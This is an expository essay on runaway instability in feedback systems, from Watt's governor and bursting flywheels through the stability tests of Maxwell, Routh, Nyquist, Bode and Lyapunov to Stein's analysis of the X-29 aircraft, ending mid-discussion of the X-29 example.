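# Runaway instability in feedback systems and the design of fail-safe control

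## Feedback, equilibrium and why an unstable machine breaks

In a feedback system, the result of an action changes the next action. A heater with a thermostat is one example, and a car with a driver is another. Most feedback systems hold some quantity steady, such as a temperature or a speed. In others, a small disturbance sets off a response that enlarges it, the larger disturbance brings a larger response, and the system moves away from its intended state until a limit stops it or something breaks. Engineers call this growth runaway. Fail-safe control means designing a system so that the faults its designers foresee lead to a safe state, one in which operators can leave the system without harm to anyone.

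Control engineers call the machine or process under control the plant, and whatever measures the plant and acts on it the controller. The controller may be a mechanism, a program or a person. In a nineteenth-century steam mill, the plant was the engine with its flywheel, a heavy wheel whose inertia evens out the speed. The controller was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted to the steam engine in the late 1780s. Two steel balls hang on hinged arms from a shaft that the engine turns through a belt or gears. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. If workers connect another loom, the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The path from speed to balls to valve to steam, and back to speed, is the loop. Ball and Holmes point out in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos* that the disturbance itself drives the correction.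 They cite an estimate of 75,000 Watt governors in England alone by 1868.

The governor works by negative feedback, meaning that its response opposes the deviation that caused it. In positive feedback, the response adds to the deviation. If a fitter connected the linkage backwards, so that the balls opened the valve as they swung outward, the same parts would form a positive loop. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes negative feedback as control by the margin of error, which is how far a machine is from its goal. It also warns that a negative loop with too little damping (friction or other resistance to motion) becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, so connecting the linkage correctly is not enough to make the loop safe.

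### Three ways to lack a stable equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Mathematicians also use a weaker notion, Lyapunov stability, which requires only that the system stay close to the equilibrium. An engine whose speed always wandered slightly around its set value would meet this weaker requirement, though the uneven speed might still affect the quality of the cloth in a mill.

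A machine may have no balance point at all. Ball and Holmes give the speed ω of a governed engine by the equation

J dω/dt = k cos φ − F

Here J is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to a change of speed), φ is the angle between the governor's arms and its shaft, k cos φ is the turning force from the steam, and F is the load. The speed holds steady only while the steam's turning force equals the load. If a drive belt slips off, so that F falls to zero, and the valve sticks open, the right-hand side is positive at any speed and the engine accelerates. In a real engine, bearing friction and air drag increase with speed and would eventually balance the turning force, but the flywheel may burst first. Strictly, this is not runaway in the sense given above, because the turning force does not grow with the deviation, and the speed rises at a roughly constant rate. People still call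 it a "runaway engine", and it is no less dangerous to anyone nearby.

A pendulum has two equilibria, one hanging down and one upside-down. A broom standing on someone's palm is an inverted pendulum, and if it were placed exactly upright in still air, it would stay there. But this equilibrium is unstable, because once the broom leans by a degree, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull increases with the lean. The person has to keep moving their palm to correct the lean, and if they stop, the broom falls without any further fault or disturbance.

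The remaining possibility is a growing oscillation, which can occur even when every part works properly. Suppose the load on an engine rises. The engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens, but the heavy flywheel takes time to regain its speed. When it reaches the right speed, the balls and valve have not yet caught up, so too much steam is still flowing and the engine overshoots. The governor then closes the valve too far, and the engine drops further below its set speed than it did at the start. Nineteenth-century engineers called this hunting, and Maxwell explained it mathematically in *On Governors* (1868). Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, describes such motion in terms of energy. Ordinary friction opposes motion and drains energy from it. A restoring force that arrives late pushes partly in the direction the machine is already moving, so each swing receives energy from the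 power supply. Physicists call this effect negative damping.

### How fast a deviation grows

Let x be a small deviation from an unstable equilibrium. If the system drives x away from zero at a rate proportional to x itself, then

dx/dt = px, and so x(t) = x₀ exp(pt)

where x₀ is the deviation at the start. The number p is the growth rate, which control engineers also call the unstable pole. The time in which the deviation doubles is 0.69/p, since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a negative p the same formula describes a deviation that dies away, which is the stable case. For a growing oscillation, the formula gives the height of the swings.

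An idealised broom, with all its weight at the top of a light stick of length L, has p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a stick one metre long, p is about 3.1 per second, and a small lean doubles in 0.22 seconds. On a stick a quarter as long, the lean doubles in half that time, which is why a pencil is much harder to balance than a broom.

Suppose a slower system starts 0.1% away from its intended state and its deviation doubles every second. The deviation is 3.2% after five seconds, 51% after nine and 102% after ten, because ten doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024. Half of the deviation therefore develops in the last second. An operator whose dial shows nothing below 5% would see a steady needle for more than five and a half seconds, and would then have a little over four seconds to act before the deviation reached 102%. Starting ten times closer to the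 equilibrium, at 0.01%, would add only 3.3 seconds.

### Where the growth stops

The formula sets no limit on the growth, but it holds only for small deviations. Jenkins explains that the linear equations, in which every force is proportional to the deviation or its speed, are enough to show that an oscillation will grow, but that one needs the nonlinear terms to find out how large it becomes. In practice the growth can end in several ways.

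Saturation is the point at which an actuator (the part that applies the correction, such as a valve or motor) can push no harder or move no faster. A steam valve, for example, cannot open further than fully open. Maxwell described a jerking motion in the engine that grows more violent "till it reaches the limit of action of the governor". Saturation therefore limits the swings of a hunting engine. It is much worse for a plant that is unstable by itself, such as a broom balanced on a hand. Once the hand is moving as fast as it can, the correction cannot keep up with the growing lean, and the broom falls.

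Growth can also settle into an oscillation of constant size. The Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol wrote down a simple model of this in the 1920s, for electrical circuits:

V″ − (α − βV²)V′ + ω²V = 0

V is the voltage, the primes denote rates of change, ω now stands for the circuit's natural frequency, and α and β are positive constants. When V is small, the bracket is positive, so the damping is negative and the swings grow. When V is large, the bracket is negative and the damping removes energy. The energy gained and lost over a full cycle balance at an amplitude of 2√(α/β). In the numerical solutions that Jenkins plots, with α and β equal, an oscillation that starts at 0.1 grows to an amplitude of 2, and one that starts at 4 shrinks to it. In a machine in this condition, the shaking doesn't grow without limit, but it continues at that amplitude for as long as the machine has power.

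The system may instead settle into a new equilibrium. A falling pendulum swings past its lowest point, loses energy to friction and eventually hangs at rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what was attached to it. Sometimes the structure fails before anything else limits the motion. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 after its twisting produced vortices in the wind that reinforced the twisting. Jenkins argues that a steady wind was enough, because the bridge's own motion set the timing of the pushes. Jenkins rejects the explanation, common in introductory physics books, that the wind happened to push at the bridge's natural frequency.

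### The bursting flywheel

A flywheel shows in numbers why a machine that leaves its equilibrium may break well before friction or steam supply limits it. Consider a short piece of the rim, of length s, density ρ and cross-section A, moving at speed v around a circle of radius r. To stay on the circle it needs an inward force of ρAs·v²/r. The neighbouring parts of the rim supply this force by pulling on its two ends. Because the ends point in slightly different directions, a tension T in the rim gives an inward force of T·s/r. Setting the two equal gives T = ρAv², and the stress, which is tension divided by area, is

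σ = ρv²

The radius and the thickness both cancel out. Cast iron has a density of about 7,200 kg/m³, so a rim moving at 60 m/s carries about 26 MPa (megapascals, or millions of newtons per square metre). At 120 m/s it carries about 104 MPa, near the strength of weak cast iron. Doubling the speed quadruples the stress. The National Library of New Zealand's *Engine Fly-Wheels*, a 1921 newspaper article, gives this rule as the reason wheels that are amply safe at running speed break apart without warning. Designers could not solve the problem by adding metal, because a heavier rim is stronger but pulls outward harder in the same proportion.

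The formula describes a perfect ring, and real wheels were much weaker. The 1921 article set a limit of a mile a minute, about 27 m/s, for one-piece cast-iron wheels, and a much lower one for wheels assembled from segments, because some rim joints had only a quarter of the strength of the solid rim. By the square law, such a joint halves the bursting speed, from 120 m/s to 60. Spokes weaken the wheel further because they hold the rim back at a few points and let it bend outward between them, and castings contain flaws. *The Danger of Run Away Engines*, in Gas Engine Magazine, gives collectors of old engines a formula that predicts small spoked wheels will fail at rim speeds of 31 or 32 m/s. The ring stress at those speeds is only about 7 MPa, so this is probably a cautious limit rather than a measured bursting speed. Still, 60 m/s was not a safe operating speed for an ordinary mill wheel.

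Wheels usually exceeded their speed limit because the feedback loop failed. The 1921 article, also in the newspaper archive Papers Past, names defective governors or valve gear as the most common cause of burst flywheels. In 1896 a 24-foot wheel weighing 50,000 pounds burst at midnight in the American Wire Company's mill in Cleveland and broke all the electric wires in the plant almost at once. Its normal speed was 75 revolutions per minute, or 29 m/s at the rim. According to the *American Machinist* article that Farm Collector reprints, the engine had been running faster than normal and putting heavy stress on the governor belt. The belt is a weak point because, if it slips off, the governor's balls drop as they would on an engine running too slowly, and the governor opens the valve.

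Accident reports of this kind are better evidence of the overspeed than of its cause. When a 40-foot driving wheel broke apart in a mill at Manchester, New Hampshire, a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers said that the governor "seems" to have clogged. The New England Historical Society, describing what appears to be the same accident, says the power supply grew more and more unstable beforehand, with carding machines on one side of the engine stopping for lack of power while looms on the other ran too fast. An assistant was already cutting the power to the engine when it failed.

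### From engines to animals and societies

Feedback also spread beyond engineering through the idea of over-correction. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* illustrates over-correction with a ship's steering engine. If the mechanism has some delay and corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, the next correction makes it overshoot further the other way, and the mechanism finally breaks down.

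If people also steer their limbs by feedback, some patients should show the same fault. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of a condition in which someone reaching for a pencil overshoots and falls into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. The paper that the three then wrote describes a patient with this tremor lifting a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The result carries some weight because Wiener and Bigelow asked about the condition before they knew it existed. But the likeness they found was between two outward motions, and the three men only suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback.

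Wiener's circle named the new field cybernetics in 1947, from the Greek for steersman. They chose the name partly in honour of Maxwell's paper, since "governor" comes from the same root. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early talk on the subject, treats energy as irrelevant because the loop carries information. That abstraction let the same vocabulary describe engines and nervous systems, but it leaves out much that matters to someone standing next to the machine. The loop determines whether a deviation grows, but the steam supplies the force that breaks the wheel, so shutting off the steam ends the danger even if nobody has repaired the loop.

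The last chapter of Wiener's original edition applied the subject to language and society, and writers still extend it this way. Ball and Holmes list thermal explosions, ecological "arms races" and economic depressions as consequences of unstable feedback, but the evidence for the three is not equally good. Chemists can measure how fast a reaction gives off heat at each temperature and calculate p from that. Economists have no comparably reliable equation for a depression, so calling one a runaway is a hypothesis until someone shows that the loop exists and that its response adds to the deviation.

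## Testing whether a loop settles

Before anyone builds a loop, its designer wants to know whether it will settle and how much it could change and still settle. Engineers and mathematicians developed tests for this in three settings: steam and water power in the nineteenth century, long-distance telephony in the 1920s and 1930s, and Russian mechanics, whose results reached most Western engineers only around 1960. A designer can still use these tests in that order, starting with an equation for small deviations.

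### The roots of the characteristic equation

Take a steam engine with a Watt governor, and let x be a small deviation of its speed from the set value. Suppose that x obeys

d³x/dt³ + 2 d²x/dt² + 3 dx/dt + Kx = 0

with time in seconds. The equation is of third order (its highest derivative is the third) because three things in the machine take time to change: the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the governor's arms, and the speed at which the arms move. K is the loop gain, the strength of the correction for a given deviation. It is larger if the valve admits more steam for each degree of arm movement, or if the flywheel is lighter. The 2 and the 3 are round numbers for illustration.

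If x has the form exp(st), each derivative simply multiplies it by s, so the equation holds only when

s³ + 2s² + 3s + K = 0

Engineers call this the characteristic equation. A real root s gives steady growth or decay, and a positive real root is the growth rate p from the previous section. Roots can also come in pairs a ± bi, where i is the square root of −1. Such a pair describes an oscillation, exp(at) cos(bt), whose swings grow if a is positive and shrink if a is negative.

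Maxwell set this out in 1868. A disturbance can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less. A good governor allows only the motions that die away, so every real root, and the real part of every complex root, must be negative. Maxwell added that inventors usually thought only about the real root, because it describes the way they meant the machine to act. The example engine shows all four motions, and the border between the two oscillations, as K changes:

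| K | Root or pair with the largest real part | What a small deviation does |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.64 | grows steadily, doubling every 1.1 s |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | dies away steadily, halving every 6.5 s |
| 3 | −0.30 ± 1.44i | oscillates, the swings halving every 2.3 s |
| 6 | ±1.73i | oscillates at constant size, one swing every 3.6 s |
| 8 | 0.12 ± 1.88i | oscillates, the swings doubling every 5.6 s |

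A negative K means that someone has connected the linkage backwards. When K is positive, increasing the gain at first makes the engine settle faster, but increasing it further makes the engine hunt. Maxwell's colleague Fleeming Jenkin had a governor with adjustable regulating power that behaved the same way. As that power increased, the regulation became faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk.

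It is possible to find the limit without solving the cubic. At the border between shrinking and growing, the oscillation keeps a constant size, so s = iω for some frequency ω. Substituting this gives

−iω³ − 2ω² + 3iω + K = 0

The terms with i cancel only if ω² = 3, and the others only if K = 2ω² = 6. The loop is therefore stable for K between 0 and 6, and at K = 6 it oscillates at √3 radians per second. For any equation s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ = 0 with positive coefficients, the same reasoning gives the stability condition a₁a₂ > a₃. Maxwell's results for third-order governors amount to the same condition.

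### What accuracy costs in stability

Maxwell distinguished moderators from true governors. A moderator applies a correction in proportion to the error in speed. If the driving power increases, the engine settles at a slightly higher speed, because without some error there would be no correction. Watt's device is strictly a moderator, according to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015). In a true governor, the correction keeps increasing as long as the speed is too high, so the engine can settle only at exactly the set speed. Control engineers now call this integral action.

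Jenkin's machine worked this way. When the shaft ran too fast, rotating weights rubbed against a loose wheel and turned it, and the wheel gradually tightened a brake. A falling weight turned the wheel back when the speed was too low. Maxwell's condition for this governor to settle is

(F/M + Y/B) Y > G

M is the inertia of the machine and B that of the loose wheel. F, which stood for the load in the previous section, is now the force on the wheel for each unit of excess speed. Y is the viscous drag on the wheel, and G is the braking force for each unit of its travel. If Y is zero, the left side is zero, so a frictionless governor of this kind is unstable at every brake setting. Maxwell's remedy was to hang the weight in a viscous liquid.

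Ivan Vyshnegradskii, director of the technological institute in St Petersburg and later Russia's finance minister, analysed the ordinary engine governor independently in 1876. His condition, which Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, a lecture at Lund University, gives in terms of the angle of the arms, comes down to

bJν/m > 1

for arms of unit length. Here b is the friction in the governor, J the flywheel's moment of inertia, m the mass of the balls, and ν the drop in steady speed when the load rises by one unit. Heavier balls, less friction and a lighter flywheel all make the engine more likely to hunt, and so does a smaller ν, which is to say a more accurate governor. Some of these changes look like improvements. A mechanic who oiled the joints of a quiet engine, or adjusted its linkage to hold the speed more closely, could set it hunting. In the example engine with K = 3, fitting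 a flywheel with half the inertia would double K and bring the loop exactly to its limit.

### Equations of higher order

Adding parts raises the order of the equation. When Maxwell combined two governors, one working through the other, the equation was of the fifth order:

n⁵ + pn⁴ + qn³ + rn² + sn + t = 0

For a machine whose motion is governed by the equation n⁵ + pn⁴ + qn³ + rn² + sn + t = 0, Maxwell found two conditions necessary for stability, pq > r and ps > t, but admitted that he could not show they were sufficient. They are not sufficient, because the equation n⁵ + n⁴ + 2n³ + n² + 3n + 1 = 0 meets both but has a pair of roots with a positive real part.

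Edward Routh, who had beaten Maxwell to first place in the Cambridge mathematics examination of 1854, solved the general problem in an essay that won the university's Adams Prize in 1877, with Maxwell as one of those judging it. Routh's method arranges the coefficients in rows and computes each further row from the two above it. For the example engine the rows are:

| Row | First entry | Second entry |
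|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | K |
| 3 | (2 × 3 − 1 × K)/2 = (6 − K)/2 | 0 |
| 4 | K | |

The loop is stable if every entry in the first column is positive. If some are negative, the number of sign changes down the column equals the number of growing roots. At K = 8 the column is 1, 2, −1, 8, and its two sign changes correspond to the pair of roots that produce the growing oscillation. For the fifth-order equation above, the column is 1, 1, 1, −1, 3, 1, so it also has two growing roots.

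The problem came up again in Zurich, where Aurel Stodola was working on the control of high-pressure water turbines and had a seventh-order model. He took the problem to the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, who found an equivalent test that uses determinants. Stodola published the criterion in 1894, and Hurwitz's own paper followed in 1895. Neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the problem in the 1850s.

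Few engine builders used any of this. Åström cites the historian Stuart Bennett's finding that for many years knowledge of the stability conditions did not spread beyond a small scientific circle around Maxwell. Some students had learned of them by 1897, when an engineering examination covered the stability of governors, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*.

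### Amplifiers that sang

Long-distance telephone lines need amplifiers at intervals, and every amplifier distorts the signal slightly. Åström, in *The Feedback Amplifier*, another lecture in the same series, calculates that if each amplifier adds 1% distortion, a chain of a hundred adds 74%. Harold Black, an engineer at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company's laboratories, thought of a cure on a ferry across the Hudson in August 1927. Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, describes building an amplifier with far more gain than it needs and feeding part of the output back to the input so as to throw the excess away. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by μ, and the return path multiplies the output by β, the gain of the whole is

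μ/(1 − μβ)

When μβ is much larger than 1, this is close to −1/β. It then depends almost entirely on the return path, which can consist of a few stable passive parts, and hardly at all on the vacuum tubes. When Black's group raised the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts, the gain changed by less than 0.01 decibels. In an ordinary amplifier of similar size it would have changed by about 0.7. (Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which 6 decibels is a factor of about 2 in signal strength and 20 decibels a factor of 10.)

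Such amplifiers often "sang", meaning they oscillated by themselves, usually at frequencies far outside the speech range they had to carry. Every part of the loop makes a signal lag slightly. At a high enough frequency the lags add up to half a cycle, and feedback that should oppose the signal reinforces it, as in a hunting engine.

Black first suspected that an amplifier would oscillate, or "sing", whenever a signal came back around the loop in phase and at least as strong as when it left. His experiments suggested that the rule was more complicated, so he consulted a colleague, Harry Nyquist. By Black's account, which Åström quotes, the Patent Office relied on a cruder rule, citing papers that said the output could not be connected back to the input unless the loop gain was below 1. The loop gain of Black's amplifier was in the hundreds. He applied in 1928 and received the patent in 1937,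 after submitting evidence that 70 of the amplifiers were working. Signals had passed through these amplifiers in series during a field trial near Morristown, New Jersey, which IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past* dates to 1930 and 1931.

The objection was reasonable on its face. Suppose that each trip round a loop multiplies the signal by −10. A signal of 1 comes back as −10, then as 100, then as −1,000, and the total appears to grow without limit. Nyquist later explained that these numbers describe steady signals that have been present forever. At any given moment after someone switches the amplifier on, the signals that will become very large have barely begun. Nyquist, in *Regeneration Theory* (1932), works this out for a loop with a single capacitor, in which the successive trips add up to

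−B exp(−αt) × (1 − Bt + B²t²/2 − B³t³/6 + …)

where B measures the strength of the loop and α is the rate at which the circuit's response fades without feedback. The individual terms become enormous, but the bracket equals exp(−Bt). The total therefore dies away, and it does so faster when the loop is stronger.

### Nyquist's curve

To apply Nyquist's test, an engineer cuts the loop at one point, feeds a steady sine wave into one side of the cut and measures what comes back on the other. At each frequency, the engineer records the size of the returning wave relative to the one sent in, and how far it lags. These two numbers are plotted as a distance and a direction from the origin, and the points form a curve as the frequency rises from zero. The critical point on the plot is −1 (Nyquist, with the opposite sign convention, used +1). There the wave returns at its original size but upside down,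 and negative feedback inverts it again, so it exactly replaces the wave sent in. The loop is stable if the curve and its mirror image together do not encircle the critical point.

For the engine, cutting the loop gives

L(iω) = K / (iω (3 − ω² + 2iω))

At ω = √3, the 3 and the ω² cancel and L equals −K/6. With K = 3, the curve crosses the real axis at −0.5, short of the critical point at −1. With K = 6, the curve passes through the critical point, and with a larger K it encircles that point. The limit of K = 6 matches the one from the roots because both methods use the same equation.

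The new method had practical advantages. The control pioneer Hendrik Bode once counted the order of the equations for an amplifier he had just designed and got 55. No one could have solved for the roots by hand, but anyone with an oscillator and a meter could measure the curve. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* (1934) emphasises that the criterion also applies to any arrangement of amplifier and circuit. Åström also reports a recollection by Erik Persson, an engineer at the Swedish company ASEA, who said that around 1950 his group used to solve the characteristic equation on a mechanical calculator. If the result was unstable, they did not know what to change. Nyquist's curve showed them which range of frequencies was causing the trouble, which gave them an idea of what to alter.

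The simple form of the rule assumes that the loop is stable while it is cut. The engine is a borderline case, because a flywheel without a governor keeps any change in its speed, and engineers handle this by taking the curve around zero frequency. If the plant is unstable by itself, like a balanced broom, the curve must encircle the critical point anticlockwise once for each growing root of the cut loop. If the gain is too low, the curve does not encircle the point and the broom falls.

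Nyquist found that some loops that are stable with the feedback disconnected are also stable at low gain, become unstable as the gain rises, and then become stable again at still higher gain. Engineers call stability in this second range conditional. Bode advises against relying on it in *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (1940), because such an amplifier may oscillate when its tubes weaken with age or while their gain is still rising after switch-on. Reducing the gain of a troublesome loop therefore does not always make it safer. Saturation can also destabilise a conditionally stable loop by lowering its effective gain, since an actuator at its limit responds less to any further increase in the error.

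### Stability margins

A loop whose curve passes just beside the critical point is stable in theory, but Bode argued that small deviations in design or manufacture would inevitably make a real amplifier unstable. Designers therefore leave a stability margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where the returning wave is as large as the one sent in.

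With K = 3, the engine has a gain margin of 2. The returning wave matches the original in size at 1.06 radians per second, where it lags by about 139 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of about 41 degrees. A designer can use the phase margin to work out how much extra delay the loop can tolerate. A pure delay of τ seconds doesn't change the size of a wave, but it adds a lag of ωτ radians. The phase margin is about 0.72 radians, so a delay of about 0.72/1.06, or 0.68 seconds, would use it up. If the steam took that much longer to respond to the valve, the engine would begin to hunt.

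In one of Bode's examples, an amplifier had a phase margin of 30 degrees, but the calculation ignored the small stray capacitances that every tube and wire has. At the critical frequency these added 35 degrees of lag, which made the amplifier unstable. Bode first tried making the loop gain fall off more steeply. That cut the nominal phase margin to 15 degrees, but it also lowered the critical frequency to a range where the stray capacitances added just under 15 degrees of lag. The amplifier was now stable, but with almost no margin.

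A substantial margin required a larger reduction in feedback. In another of Bode's examples, the circuit could support at most 43 decibels of feedback with no margin, but only 29 decibels, about a fifth as much, with a phase margin of 30 degrees and a gain margin of 9 decibels. Bode also calculated that an amplifier with 30 decibels of feedback needs a controlled response over a frequency range at least sixteen times as wide as the band it has to carry. The designer therefore has to know how the hardware behaves at frequencies outside that band.

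Each margin applies to a change in one quantity while everything else stays as designed. If K in the engine rises by half, from 3 to 4.5, the loop is still stable and some gain margin remains, but the delay it can tolerate drops from 0.68 seconds to 0.19. If an engineer approved the higher gain and, separately, a slower valve with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the engine would be unstable, even though either change alone would be acceptable.

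### Lyapunov's energy-like function

Root and frequency tests assume that the loop is linear, and Nyquist adopted the assumption deliberately by imagining an amplifier of unlimited power. Far from an equilibrium it can fail badly. Consider a system with the equation

dx/dt = −x + x³

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ passes the linear test, because x³ is negligible near zero and the only root is −1. If x starts at 0.9, it returns toward zero and drops below 0.1 after about 3 seconds. If x starts at 1.1, the cubic term is larger than the linear one, and x grows beyond any limit within 0.9 seconds.

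In his 1892 doctoral dissertation, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov provided a way to find such boundaries. His method generalises the argument that a pendulum with friction must come to rest, whatever path it takes, because it keeps losing energy. Lyapunov replaced energy with any function V of the system's state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere around it, and always decreasing as the system moves. A designer who finds such a function has proved that the system must return to the equilibrium.

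For the cubic system, V = x²/2 will do. Its rate of change is x times dx/dt:

dV/dt = x(−x + x³) = −x²(1 − x²)

This is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero, so the system returns to zero from anywhere in that range. When x is below −1 or above 1, it is positive, so V increases and the system runs away. The points −1 and 1 are unstable equilibria, like the upright broom. A linear test at zero does not detect them, and an operator who had seen only small disturbances would have no reason to expect them.

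In this example V gives the exact boundary because there is only one variable. With several variables, there is no general method for finding a suitable function, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the system is stable. A poorly chosen V may also prove safety for a much smaller region than the true one, though engineers can still use the smaller region as an operating limit. Linear systems are easier because a stable one always has a suitable quadratic V, which a computer can find by solving a set of linear equations.

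Most Western engineers did not use Lyapunov's method for over sixty years. Åström says that the United States began a complete translation of the main Soviet control journal in 1957 because of the Sputnik launch. In 1959 the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz told the US Air Force that Lyapunov's methods had been "almost completely ignored outside the USSR".

### How a loop can pass and still fail

A model can be wrong because it omits something that seems too small to matter. Nyquist's paper includes a circuit whose curve stays clear of the critical point at high gain, so the loop appears to be stable. However, the rule requires a response that falls to zero, and the formula for this circuit implies that it still passes signals at infinitely high frequencies, which no real circuit does. Any actual wiring has a little stray capacitance, which brings the curve back to zero, and on the way there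 the curve encloses the critical point. The loop is therefore unstable however small the capacitance is, and a smaller capacitance makes the deviation grow faster. If the stray capacitance responds a thousand times faster than the modelled time unit, the deviation grows at a rate of about 500 per unit, and halving the response time roughly doubles this rate.

The model may also include every part and have several slightly wrong numbers. Suppose that each of the engine's three coefficients, 2, 3 and K = 3, could be wrong by the same fraction e. In the worst case the first two are too high in the model and K is too low, and the condition a₁a₂ > a₃ becomes

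6(1 − e)² > 3(1 + e)

which fails when e reaches about 0.22. An engine with a gain margin of 2 can therefore become unstable through errors of 22%, if they all occur together in the wrong direction. For equations of higher order, a theorem by Vladimir Kharitonov, which Åström's lecture on governors sets out, reduces the check to four extreme combinations of the coefficients. The answer is only as good as the ranges that the designer assumes.

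Finally, the numbers may change while the machine is running. If they drift slowly, as tubes do when they age, an engineer can repeat the tests from time to time. Fast changes are more dangerous, because a loop that is stable at every fixed setting can be unstable when it moves between them. A playground swing comes to rest if the child on it stays crouched or stays standing, but it goes higher and higher if the child stands up each time it passes its lowest point and crouches at each end. A controller that retunes itself during operation changes the loop in a similar way. Testing each setting separately does not prove that the loop will settle, but finding one function V that decreases at every setting does.

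## Estimating whether an unstable system can be held

A designer can use the tests in the previous section to check whether a particular loop settles. For an unstable plant, a controller that passes is usually easy to find, because standard calculations will produce one if the sensors can detect the unstable motion and the actuators can act on it. But the same controller may be useless in the real machine because the hardware is too slow or too weak to carry out its commands.

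In December 1989 Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, gave the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989). The lecture rests on three facts about unstable plants. They are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate. They become dangerous as soon as the controller stops working. A controller with limited force can hold them only near their equilibrium, however good its design. In the printed version (Stein, 2003), he argues that engineers claimed to know these facts but did not always act on them. His examples include two unstable aircraft and the Chernobyl reactor.

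### Sensitivity and Bode's integral

Let L be the factor by which a wave changes on one trip round the cut loop, as in Nyquist's test. Feedback then multiplies the effect of a disturbance by

S = 1/(1 + L)

Engineers call S the sensitivity function. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where its size, |S|, is below 1 and enlarges them where |S| is above 1. In the steam engine of the previous section, with K = 3, |S| is about 0.1 at 0.1 radians per second, so the governor removes nine-tenths of a slow disturbance. At √3 radians per second, L is −0.5 and |S| is 2, so the governor doubles a disturbance. The distance from Nyquist's curve to the critical point is 1/|S|, so a high peak in |S| means the loop is close to instability.

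Bode found that designers cannot avoid this trade. If the plant and the controller are both stable by themselves, and both respond less and less at high frequencies, then

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, and the two areas cancel exactly. For an unstable plant the total is

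∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the growth rates of the plant's unstable motions. The harm now exceeds the benefit, and the excess increases with the growth rate. Both formulas hold for every controller that stabilises the plant. Stein, who had trained in the 1960s, first came across the second one in a conference talk in 1983. He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who has to pile the earth up somewhere else.

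The integral restricts designs in practice because a physical loop stays close to its design only up to a certain frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, Ωₐ. A digital controller samples the plant only so many times a second, structures bend, and actuators run out of power. Ωₐ depends on this hardware, so no method of design can raise it. Above Ωₐ, the designer can count only on the response fading quickly, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below it. Some theorists thought a designer could avoid this limit by spreading the dirt in a thin layer over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein replied that even a thin layer needs a loop that follows its design very precisely over that whole range, which no physical loop does.

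Stein applied this to a person balancing a stick. He took the person's available bandwidth to be about 2 hertz, or 12.5 radians per second. If |S| has the same value s at every frequency up to Ωₐ, the integral becomes Ωₐ ln s = πp, so

s = exp(πp/Ωₐ)

The value of s is about 2.2 for the one-metre stick, with p = 3.1 per second, 4.8 for the 25-centimetre stick, and 7.6 for a 15-centimetre pencil. For the pencil, the Nyquist curve comes within 0.13 of the critical point, where almost any small error in the person's timing or strength makes the loop unstable. Practice can improve the timing only within this limit.

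### The X-29

Stein had helped with the controls of the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. When the nose rises, the lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes choose an unstable aircraft because a stable one needs a tail that pushes downward, which adds weight and works against the lift of the wings. The X-29's designers wanted a slight instability at supersonic speed. But the lift acts further forward at subsonic speed, where the growth rate reached 6 per second, enough to double a pitch error in 0.12 seconds. Flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long.

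Stein estimated how far each part of the loop could be trusted:

| Part of the loop | Approximate limit (rad/s) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 120 or more | the sensors' own response |
| Airflow over the control surfaces | 100 | air has mass and takes time to follow |
| Hydraulic actuators | 70, for small movements | valves, compressible fluid, local bending |
| Airframe | 40 | the fuselage bends, at a frequency that shifts with fuel and load |
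| Flight computers | 30 to 40 | 80 updates a second |

The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second. The designers also wanted good control of slow motions, up to Ω₁ = 3 radians per second. The cheapest way to get it is to let |S| rise in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ and then stay flat at its peak s until Ωₐ. The rising part contributes −Ω₁ to the integral, so

Ωₐ ln s − Ω₁ = πp, and s = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

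With the X-29's numbers, this is exp(21.8/40), or about 1.73. Stein gives about 1.75. A stable aircraft with the same hardware and the same control of slow motions would need a peak of only 1.08.

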